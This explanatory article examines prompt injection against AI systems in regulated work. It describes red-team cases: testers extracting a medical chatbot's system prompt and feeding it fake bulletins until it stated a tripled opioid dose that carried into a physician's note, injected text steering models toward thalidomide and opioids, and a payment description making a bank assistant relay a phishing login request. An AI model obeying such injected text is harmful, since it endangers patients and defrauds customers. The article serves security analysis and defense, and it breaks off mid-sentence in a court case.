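# Prompt injection and input validation in language-model assistants for regulated industries

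## What prompt injection is and why regulated work is exposed

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Hospitals, banks, law firms and courts use assistants, which are products built on these models, to answer questions or carry out tasks for staff and customers. Assistants read a lot of text that their operators did not write, including patients' messages, referral letters, payment references and the other side's court filings. If the model follows a sentence in that text as a command, the person who wrote it gains some control over the answer, and sometimes over what the assistant does next.

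### How a request becomes a reply

The US standards agency NIST (2025) illustrates how an assistant normally works in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, telling it to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. A user asks for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020. The assistant's software searches a store of documents, finds two that look relevant, and adds them to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, lets an assistant use information that was not in the model's training data, such as last quarter's accounts or this morning's blood test. The model replies that ACME made $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. When the user then asks about operating cash flow, the software sends the model the earlier exchange along with the new question.

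All of this reaches the model as one sequence. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's message and *d* for the retrieved documents. At every step the model estimates

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*, reply so far)

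and the operator's rules, the user's question and a stranger's document all stand to the right of the bar, on the same footing. The calculation has no separate slot for commands.

Developers mark the sequence with role tags, special tokens that label each stretch as system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or material that a tool has fetched from outside. Training should teach the model to rank these labels, so that the system prompt outranks the user and fetched material informs the reply without directing it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how reliably models follow the labels in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag around a given token from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn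 only the effect of the tags.

They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with no tags and 85 per cent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's text, so the wording outweighed the label. This was one conversation in one model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Confusion about the source of the text was also linked to how an assistant behaved. Across 1,000 attempts to make it leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

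### Where untrusted text enters

Untrusted text is any text in the model's input that someone other than the operator could have written or altered. In the ACME example, outsiders cannot write or alter the system prompt, but the user's question is untrusted, and so are both retrieved documents unless the operator tightly controls the document store.

In direct injection, the attacker's instructions are in the message sent to the assistant as the user's own. Researchers have tested this on medical chatbots. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material the assistant reads, such as a record, document, payment reference or image. An indirect attacker does not need to use the assistant, only to be able to change something it will later read, which NIST calls resource control. NIST also notes that the user is often the one harmed by indirect injection, whereas a direct attacker is normally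 the user.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the first account of indirect injection, lists several routes. The injected text may be in a web page that a search retrieves, an email sent to a mailbox the assistant reads, or an image. A user may also copy it from a website and paste it into the chat without looking closely. The pasted text is a direct injection by position, because it arrives as the user's own message, but a stranger wrote it and the user is the victim. An operator who assumes that everything in the user's message reflects the user's wishes will mishandle this case.

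Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. They showed that the attacks could work but gave no success rates, and the models are now several generations old. Their list of consequences is less dated, and includes data theft and text that spreads itself from mailbox to mailbox. A less dramatic consequence matters more for professional work. The assistant can summarize a document wrongly, or leave a source out, and sound as confident as it does when the summary is correct. They expected this to mislead users most often where checking is hard, such as in large documents.

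### Where the term came from

The security company Preamble privately reported the prompt injection flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The name caught on that September, when the programmer Simon Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) for an attack Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. Goodside showed that a sentence inside a passage for translation could make the model print something else instead of translating the passage. Willison (2025) later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term on 13 May 2022. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023.

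### Jailbreaks, errors and poisoned training data

Jailbreaking means talking a model out of its safety rules. Willison (2024), quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, says prompt injection occurs only when an application combines trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a clinic's system prompt sends every question about doses to a pharmacist. A patient who gets the assistant to ignore that rule has carried out a direct injection against the clinic's application. Getting it to explain how to make a poison, which the model's developer trained it to refuse, is a jailbreak, though one message can do both.

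Sources define prompt injection differently, which matters when comparing figures. Willison objected in January 2024 that NIST's previous edition had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition uses a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers both. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, is broader still. According to SC Media, OWASP's definition covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, including a request to ignore safety guardrails. A count of prompt injections under that definition will therefore include many events that Willison would exclude.

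Models misread documents and state falsehoods even without an attacker. A summary that omits an allergy by accident looks the same as one that omits it because of an attack, but an attacker chooses the error. An accuracy rate measured on documents written in good faith is therefore a very poor guide to how a model will handle documents from someone who gains from a particular mistake.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, while the model is being trained. An attacker who controls some of the training text can make the model misbehave whenever, for example, a certain trigger word appears, and every product built on the model inherits the fault. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while the injected text is in its input. "Poisoning" can also mean planting text in a document store from which an assistant retrieves. If the planted text gives instructions,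 this is indirect prompt injection. Retraining the model would not help in that case, and the remedy is to find and remove the document.

### The comparison with databases

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a form's name field between two pieces of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get it executed, and so read or delete the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the value separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the value as data whatever characters it contains.

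In September 2022 Willison hoped language models could use the same arrangement, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. The model still processed both fields the same way. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current language-model architecture.

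In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, was more pessimistic. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a cure. A database engine carries out commands and stores data, but a language model only ever predicts the "next token". Developers can try to detect injections, train models to give priority to instructions, or mark which text is data, but David C argues that each method imposes a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make.

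NIST, by contrast, calls the underlying flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. The two agencies are comparing different things. The causes are alike, since both kinds of system carry data and instructions in the same channel, but the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection.

David C of the NCSC writes that prompt injection may "very possibly" never go away the way SQL injection did. The argument is based on how today's models work and doesn't prove that no model could do better. It also slightly overstates the problem to say that models receive no distinction between instructions and data, since role tags are an attempt to provide one. But measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that role tags have not created a reliable boundary, and developers have not claimed that they do. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called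 prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025).

### The confused deputy

David C instead compares prompt injection to a problem that is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap at a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in the directory that held them, which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

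The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. Hardy attributes this to the compiler acting with authority from both the company and the customer, with no way to keep the two separate.

Suppose a clinic's assistant can open any patient's record and send letters. A supplier writes about an unpaid invoice, and the letter includes a sentence asking for a patient's record to be sent to the supplier's address. The supplier cannot open records itself, but if the model treats the sentence as a request from staff, the assistant will open the record and instruct the mail software to send it. Because the assistant is authorised to send letters, the mail software will carry out the instruction.

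The company first repaired Hardy's compiler by letting it declare whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy preferred a deeper change, in which anyone requesting output must supply a key that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no key to supply. Both repairs work because a compiler is an ordinary program, and its author can specify in code whose authority applies to each output. Nobody can write such rules inside a language model, because the supplier's sentence and the receptionist's request are tokens in one sequence. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Keys and permissions can still be used, but they have to be enforced by the software around the model.

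### What the NCSC advises

David C concludes from this that some risk will remain whatever an operator buys or builds, and that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. If an operator does go ahead, the main protection should come from ordinary software that limits what the assistant can do. Designers should judge the worst case by assuming that an attacker who injects text can directly use every tool the model can call. David C also recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's own author expected it to "massively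 limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The rest of the advice is about making attacks harder and detecting them. Marking outside text as data makes an injection less likely to succeed. Lists of forbidden phrases are a weak defense because an attacker can reword the request. Buyers should distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Operators should keep logs, possibly including the model's full input and output, and investigate failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries.

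SQL injection was public knowledge in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had fixed the flaw. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among those that lost data. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if organisations build language models into most of their applications before considering prompt injection.

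The NCSC returned to the subject in August 2026 with interim guidance on agents, assistants that act with some independence. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for isolation of the agent from other systems, human oversight and tight control of access. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, by the consultant Heaton (2026), adds that the guidance tells organisations to decide how much independence an agent needs before choosing any technical control, and not to rely on safety features built into the model. The NCSC had taken the same position on built-in safety features eight months earlier, and the new models released since then had not changed it.

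### What regulated work adds

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Much of what hospitals, banks and courts do is both risky and sensitive. The recommendation does not strictly cover assistants that only answer questions, but a wrong answer to a clinician can still do harm.

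Regulated work is exposed partly because clients rely on professionals whose work they cannot check, which is largely why the state licenses doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. When a professional bases a decision on an assistant's summary, the client is also relying on text that a third party may have steered. A professional who has time to go back to the source can catch the problem, but organisations usually buy the assistant to save that time.

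A leak that would embarrass a retailer is more serious for a clinic or law firm, because it breaks a legal duty of confidentiality. NIST warns that if an operator supplies material for a general summary, such as database rows or the text of a PDF, the assistant can repeat it word for word to someone who simply asks. A third party can also use indirect injection to extract what a user has shared with the assistant.

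Regulated organisations keep what they receive, often for years, so an injected sentence in a patient's file can enter the model's input each time an assistant retrieves that page. Good records should also help investigators afterwards, but injection can make them harder to interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to it can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. The fuller logs that David C recommends would help to reconstruct such a case, but in medicine or law they would also be another store of confidential text to protect.

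When a prompt injection succeeds in regulated work, the consequences fall on a named clinician, lawyer or firm, under duties that differ by sector and country, while whoever wrote the injected text may be anonymous and far away. Willison remarks that a person might lend a trusted friend a logged-in browser because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, but that an AI system cannot be held to account in that way.

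Finally, regulated organisations take in text from outsiders in many places, and often they cannot refuse it. David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, addressed to the software that scores it. Similarly, a court has to accept filings from parties who are hostile to each other, and a bank passes on whatever short message a payer attaches to a transfer. Researchers have studied injection in both the court and bank settings. Fixed input rules help when a field has a fixed form, so software can reject anything in a date-of-birth box that is not a date. But a box for a patient's own account of their symptoms has to accept ordinary sentences, which can include instructions.

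## Injected text in the user's message: two tests of medical chatbots

A chatbot that takes a medical history has to accept whatever the patient types, and two groups have tested what happens when some of that text is malicious. Mindgard, a London security company, got a commercial chatbot that the public uses to state a dangerous dose of an opioid, but the news accounts of its test give no success rate. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often injected text changed the medical advice of six general-purpose models. They simulated the patients, however, and tested the models without the checks that a finished medical product might add.

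### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a free chatbot that discusses symptoms and possible diagnoses, and a telehealth clinic where users can then see a physician by video for $39. In its proposal to the state of Utah, the company says the chatbot has had more than 14 million chats so far and is used by tens of thousands of people a day (attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

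Mindgard tested this public chatbot in January 2026 and published its report in March. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, the testers first got the bot to reveal parts of its system prompt. They learned about its safeguards, and its replies gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. They then gave it notices from an invented medical authority, presented as guidance issued after that date, and the bot treated them as real.

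Axios first reported the results in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The bot gave the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which is three times the usual dose for most adults. It also falsely stated that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and it classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that targets like this were among the easiest of his career. Mindgard sells tools for finding such flaws, so it benefits from alarming results, but Doctronic has not disputed that its bot produced the text.

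Invented notices are hard for a model to reject because real ones look much the same. Regulators change doses and withdraw drugs after a model's training ends, and a useful medical chatbot has to use such updates when its operator supplies them. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that language models cannot truly verify what they read. Ye and colleagues found that wording can influence a model more than role tags do, which may also help explain why official-sounding text worked in the user's messages, though they did not study Doctronic's bot.

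The false dose was a direct injection under Willison's distinction, because it overrode the clinical guidance that Doctronic had built into its product. The testers also got the bot to discuss making an illegal drug, which was a jailbreak, though the press used that term for the whole test.

Mindgard told Axios that it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard told Doctronic that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket again on 29 January. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and runs its own adversarial tests.

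### From the chat to the physician's note

Most of the changes lasted for a single session, so they could affect only the conversation in progress. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*, which summarises a report in The Register, describes the exception involving the SOAP note that the bot prepares for a physician. A SOAP note follows a standard clinical format that sets out what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, an assessment and a plan. Mindgard showed that the tripled OxyContin dose could enter the note, which could then go to a clinician for approval.

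Anyone reading the chat could see that the user had supplied the bulletin. But the note lists the same dose under a clinical heading, in wording the system generated, and a busy physician may never open the chat. A physician should still notice a tripled opioid dose, but might miss a plausible change to a routine drug. The news accounts describe a demonstration, and none of them reports that a physician approved an altered note or that a pharmacy filled a prescription because of one.

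### What Doctronic and Utah replied

Mindgard's report drew attention largely because Doctronic also renews prescriptions in Utah. By law, only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules for one company, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025. The pilot became public on 6 January 2026, less than three weeks before Mindgard first wrote to the company.

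Doctronic and the Office both answered that Mindgard had tested a different system. Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system takes the medication from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It works from a fixed list of 190 drugs, checks doses against outside clinical databases, uses First Databank to look for drug interactions, and passes anomalies to a physician. It cannot start a new prescription, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Pavelle said a researcher might persuade the chatbot to promise something else, but the chatbot cannot rewrite the code that enforces those limits. As for improper doses of drugs on the list, he doubted there was much of a black market for statins.

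He also told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a generated note. He added that, nationwide, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it.

Pavelle and his co-chief executive, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told MedCity News that the weakness is well known and common to all language models, and that Mindgard had changed one session without affecting any other user. A second AI system, which Doctronic calls a guardian, monitors conversations in real time and can step in. Oskowitz argued that delay is dangerous too. About 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medication, often because of cost but also because renewing a prescription takes too much effort.

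The Office told MedCity News that it took the report seriously and that outside attacks of this kind can expose cases that ordinary use does not. It said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had therefore built in escalation, reporting and physician review. Garraghan replied that Mindgard could not "prove or disprove" that a separate version of the chatbot existed. Mindgard also argued that flaws in the underlying system could still matter if the surrounding safeguards failed.

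### How much the pilot's safeguards cover

The signed agreement supports much of Pavelle's description, at least as a design. A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks for the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. After these checks, the chatbot asks whether the drug still works, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether their health has changed. The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries when the parties signed and did not include OxyContin.

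An invented bulletin about standard doses would have little effect here because the dose comes from a pharmacy record. Ordinary software can compare that record with the requested renewal, regardless of the model's output about OxyContin. David C recommends this sort of limit, but it works only if the comparison happens outside the model. In its proposal, Doctronic attributes several of these steps to its "AI system" without specifying which ones a language model performs.

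The medical history is less well protected. Surescripts can confirm a dose, but it has no record of an ulcer that began last week. The patient describes their history in free text, which the model uses to judge whether a renewal is appropriate. Patients can already mislead a human doctor in the same way, so a patient who wants the drug gains little from injection over simply lying. The guardian does not remove the problem, since it also has to read the conversation.

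The agreement also requires reasonable cybersecurity and lists four examples: separate test and live environments, enough server capacity, managed equipment, and checks that nobody has tampered with software or data. None of these is aimed at text that a user types into a chat.

Doctronic supported its proposal with its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The bot's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) objects that agreeing with clinicians in a structured evaluation is different from withstanding hostile input. It calls the existence of a separate live system reassuring but not conclusive, which seems fair. Mindgard did not show that anyone could obtain a wrong prescription in Utah, and Doctronic has described its safeguards but has not published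 a comparable attack on them.

In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its own assessment in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users", and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The hard stops apply to everyone, but the assurance about typical users is a weaker answer to Mindgard than it sounds, because Mindgard's testers were imitating a quite untypical user.

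### The licensing board's objection and the pilot since then

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the Office a letter, signed by eleven of its fourteen members, recommending that it suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they argued that every refill requires a clinician's judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. They were concerned about what an automated renewal can miss when everyone involved is honest, and did not mention prompt injection or Mindgard.

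The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It adds that the board's role is advisory. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Pavelle also cited physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase.

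That review is temporary. Under the agreement as signed, physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before release and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then sample 5 to 10 per cent each month. If the sample is random, a single manipulated renewal in the last phase would have at least a 90 per cent chance of not being checked. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

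Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July 2026 and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, was worried about the blood thinners on the list, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, thought the system had so far been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial cases to doctors.

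In the first five months, the system generally agreed with physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. At about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Because a doctor approved every renewal, these results provide little evidence of how the system would perform alone, and even less of how it would respond to an attacker.

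iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026) found that the state's register still listed Doctronic in the first phase on 5 October, with a practitioner authorising every request. The agreement ran to 24 October 2026 and could continue past that date only if the state made a new decision.

### A controlled experiment on medical advice

Mindgard showed that one product could go wrong. Lee and colleagues, a team from South Korean hospitals and companies, measured how often this happens across models. Their study, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, used 12 scenarios in which a patient asks for treatment and injected text pushes the model toward a bad recommendation. Some promote red ginseng, a herbal supplement, for diabetes or during cancer treatment. Others promote oxycodone for a cough or headache, or meperidine, another opioid, for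 a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous. The worst recommendations include thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Lee and colleagues chose them because health services with few resources commonly use models of this kind. In each six-turn dialogue, the patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for treatment, the model recommended one, the patient asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice. The researchers ran every scenario on each model three times with injected text and three times without, for a total of 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

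Software added the injected text to the patient's request at the third turn. For the less extreme recommendations, the text used details of the patient's case to make the bad choice seem reasonable. For the most dangerous ones, it included false evidence, such as an invented meta-analysis or guideline excerpt credited to a reputable source. As with Mindgard's bulletins, the model had no way to confirm the claimed authority of this evidence.

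The researchers counted an injection as successful if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. Models did so in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4 per cent) and 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in every injected dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. Elsewhere the paper reports only one unsafe recommendation among the controls, but the gap is very large with either figure.

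Ginseng accounts for 45 of the 102 successes, and recommending a supplement with weak evidence behind it is a much smaller failure than recommending thalidomide. These easy cases raised the overall success rate only slightly, since the injections succeeded in 57 of the other 63 dialogues, or 90 per cent.

By the sixth turn, the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe, but the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 dialogues. This happened in 31 of 36 dialogues with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku.

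Some of that persistence would have occurred without an attack. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 injected dialogues ended with a bad recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 controls. Lee and colleagues describe the control recommendations as mildly inappropriate and attribute them to the legitimate place of opioids in pain treatment, which the models learned in training. The injection therefore accounts for only about 22 of the 50 percentage points at the last turn in this group.

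### An error in the harm totals

Five clinicians sorted the scenarios into three levels of harm, and the paper's abstract highlights a success rate of 91.7 per cent at the highest level. That figure is inconsistent with the paper's list of scenarios. Each scenario produced nine injected dialogues, three on each of three models, so the totals can easily be checked against the list.

| Level of harm | Scenarios listed | Injected dialogues | Successes as printed | Successes after correction |
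|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 |

The paper appears to have swapped the two lower rows. The six failed injections also suggest this. All were with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused thalidomide three times, at the extremely high harm level, and resisted three times in oxycodone scenarios about a cough or flu, at the high level. The corrected success rates are 93.3 per cent for extremely high harm and 91.7 per cent for high harm. The correction is small, but anyone quoting the abstract will give the wrong rate for the most dangerous drugs.

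Claude 3 Haiku's refusals look specific to thalidomide, perhaps because the drug is so notorious. Lee and colleagues write that the model also resisted recommending other drugs that pregnant women must not take, but the same count undercuts this claim. The three thalidomide refusals account for every failed injection in the pregnancy group, so all nine attempts to get methotrexate recommended in pregnancy must have worked, including the three on Haiku.

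The experiment also cannot show which kind of injected text works better. False evidence succeeded in 42 of 45 dialogues and text fitted to the patient's case in 60 of 63, but the researchers used false evidence only for the extremely harmful scenarios. Those scenarios may have been harder to attack, so false evidence could be the stronger method despite its slightly lower success rate.

### Stronger models and an altered message

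In October 2025 Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five runs each. This time they injected the text at the first turn and followed the conversation to the fourth. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 15 control runs produced an unsafe recommendation.

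In the runs where the injection succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first referred to the injected material in the second or third turn, so a reviewer who checked only the first reply would have missed it. In the run where the injection failed, the material appeared, but the model then corrected itself without prompting.

For this follow-up, the researchers simulated hostile code in the patient's web browser, such as a compromised extension, that changed the patient's message on its way to the model. This is still a direct injection, but the patient is the victim, as with the copied web text that Greshake and colleagues described. Mindgard's testers had typed the false bulletins themselves and knew they were false, whereas a patient whose message has been altered sees only a confident recommendation and has no reason to doubt it.

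Pavelle's remark about statins assumes that the attacker is a patient who wants drugs. Someone who can alter other people's messages may want something else. A company selling red ginseng, for example, would profit from the mildest recommendations in the study, which the injected text produced every time.

The browser scenario also weakens one of the study's lessons. Hostile code that can rewrite an outgoing message may well be able to rewrite the reply on the screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. The experiment is good evidence that models act on injected text when they receive it, but it does not show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers inserted the text themselves.

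### How far the results reach

The 108 injected dialogues come from 36 pairings of a model with a scenario, each run three times. Repeated runs of one pairing tend to agree, so the dialogues provide less evidence than 108 independent tests would. The follow-up used only one scenario. A model that gave way to the injection only 75% of the time would still produce the observed five successes in five runs almost a quarter of the time.

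Lee and colleagues take the follow-up as a sign that Haiku's resistance to the thalidomide attack offered little lasting protection, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and stronger model from the same company, failed to resist the attack in four of five runs. But they had also refined the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation, so it is unclear whether the defence was weaker or the attack was better. Later releases have since replaced all six models, and developers now train more heavily against injection, so these rates describe how the chatbots performed in 2025.

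The researchers also suggest that the same attacks could reach patients through health records or documents that a model retrieves. That is plausible, but they tested only text injected into the patient's message. A model should give that message more authority than retrieved material, so attacks through records or documents could succeed less often.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the main protection must be to stop the injection itself, because injected advice is hard to tell from ordinary advice once the model has given it. Utah's arrangement suggests another possible protection for prescriptions. None of the substances pushed in the 12 scenarios is on the list that Doctronic and the state signed, so software that enforces the list would block all of them, however convincing the false evidence. This would not protect patients from a chatbot that only gives advice, because someone who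 already has OxyContin at home could follow advice to triple the dose without a new prescription.

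## Injected text in payments, court filings and medical images

Mindgard and Lee et al. tested direct injection. An indirect injection can come from a stranger who sends a bank customer two cents, an opposing party in a lawsuit, or an outside clinic that supplies a scan. Researchers have shown that such injections could work in a bank's app and on images of tumours. In a Connecticut lawsuit, someone made a real attempt, but the court had no AI reading its filings.

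### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. To answer a question about recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the customer's payment records. Each record includes a description, which for an incoming payment is whatever the sender typed.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security company, Blue41, attacked the assistant by sending €0.02 to a target account with injected text in the payment description. Nothing happened until the account holder asked the assistant a routine question about recent payments. The assistant then retrieved the transfer along with the others, and its answer included a request to log in again, presented as coming from the bank. An attacker would have needed no malware, no access to the customer's phone and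 no contact with the customer beyond the payment.

This is phishing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted sender to get passwords or money. The assistant can see the customer's account, so the false request can mention real payments the attacker doesn't know about.

Payment descriptions have always let strangers write to bank customers. A customer who opens a transfer and finds a demand to log in can see that it came with two cents from an unknown account. When Bunq's assistant repeats the demand without those details, it looks like a notice from the bank. Doctronic's bot did much the same thing when it moved a false dose from the chat into a physician's note. In Hardy's example, a customer used a compiler's permission to write to a file, whereas the stranger writing to a Bunq customer gains the bank's credibility.

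Bunq already had filters. In Blue41's tests, they detected a crude injection with high confidence but missed a more careful one because it looked like ordinary transaction data and used none of the stock phrases of an attack. Vissers and Van hamme argue that the transaction description was harmless by itself and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with other data and wrote an answer. A filter that examines one description at a time therefore has little evidence of an attack. Vissers and Van hamme compare only a couple of examples, so their account doesn't show how often such filters fail.

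Blue41 discussed four kinds of remedy with Bunq. The bank could keep payment descriptions out of the model's input when a question does not need them, separate data from instructions more clearly, restrict the links an answer may contain, and monitor the assistant for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme report that the two companies then confirmed that Bunq's changes had fixed the flaw, but do not say which of the four remedies the bank adopted.

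Leaving out payment descriptions protects a customer who asks for a balance, but not one who asks what a payment was for. Separating data from instructions helps only to the extent that the model does not follow instructions in the data, and the role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will. The limit on links looks stronger against both copied and new attacks, because software can enforce it without recognising the injected text. A false login request is much less useful to a criminal if it cannot link to a fake site, although it could still include a telephone number.

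This attack would have worked even if the assistant had been unable to move money, because it only required the customer to believe the assistant's answer. Vissers and Van hamme expect the risk to grow as banks connect assistants to more tools.

Blue41 sells protection for AI assistants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that filters are not enough. This was a controlled demonstration, and the company published no success rate and reported no attack on a real customer. Still, one working example establishes that the flaw existed in a large bank's product, and most warnings about payment descriptions lack that kind of evidence.

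### Hidden text in a Connecticut lawsuit

Matthew Elliott, who is representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The chief clerk denied him a default, which is a ruling against an opponent who has failed to take a required step. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion asking the court for one.

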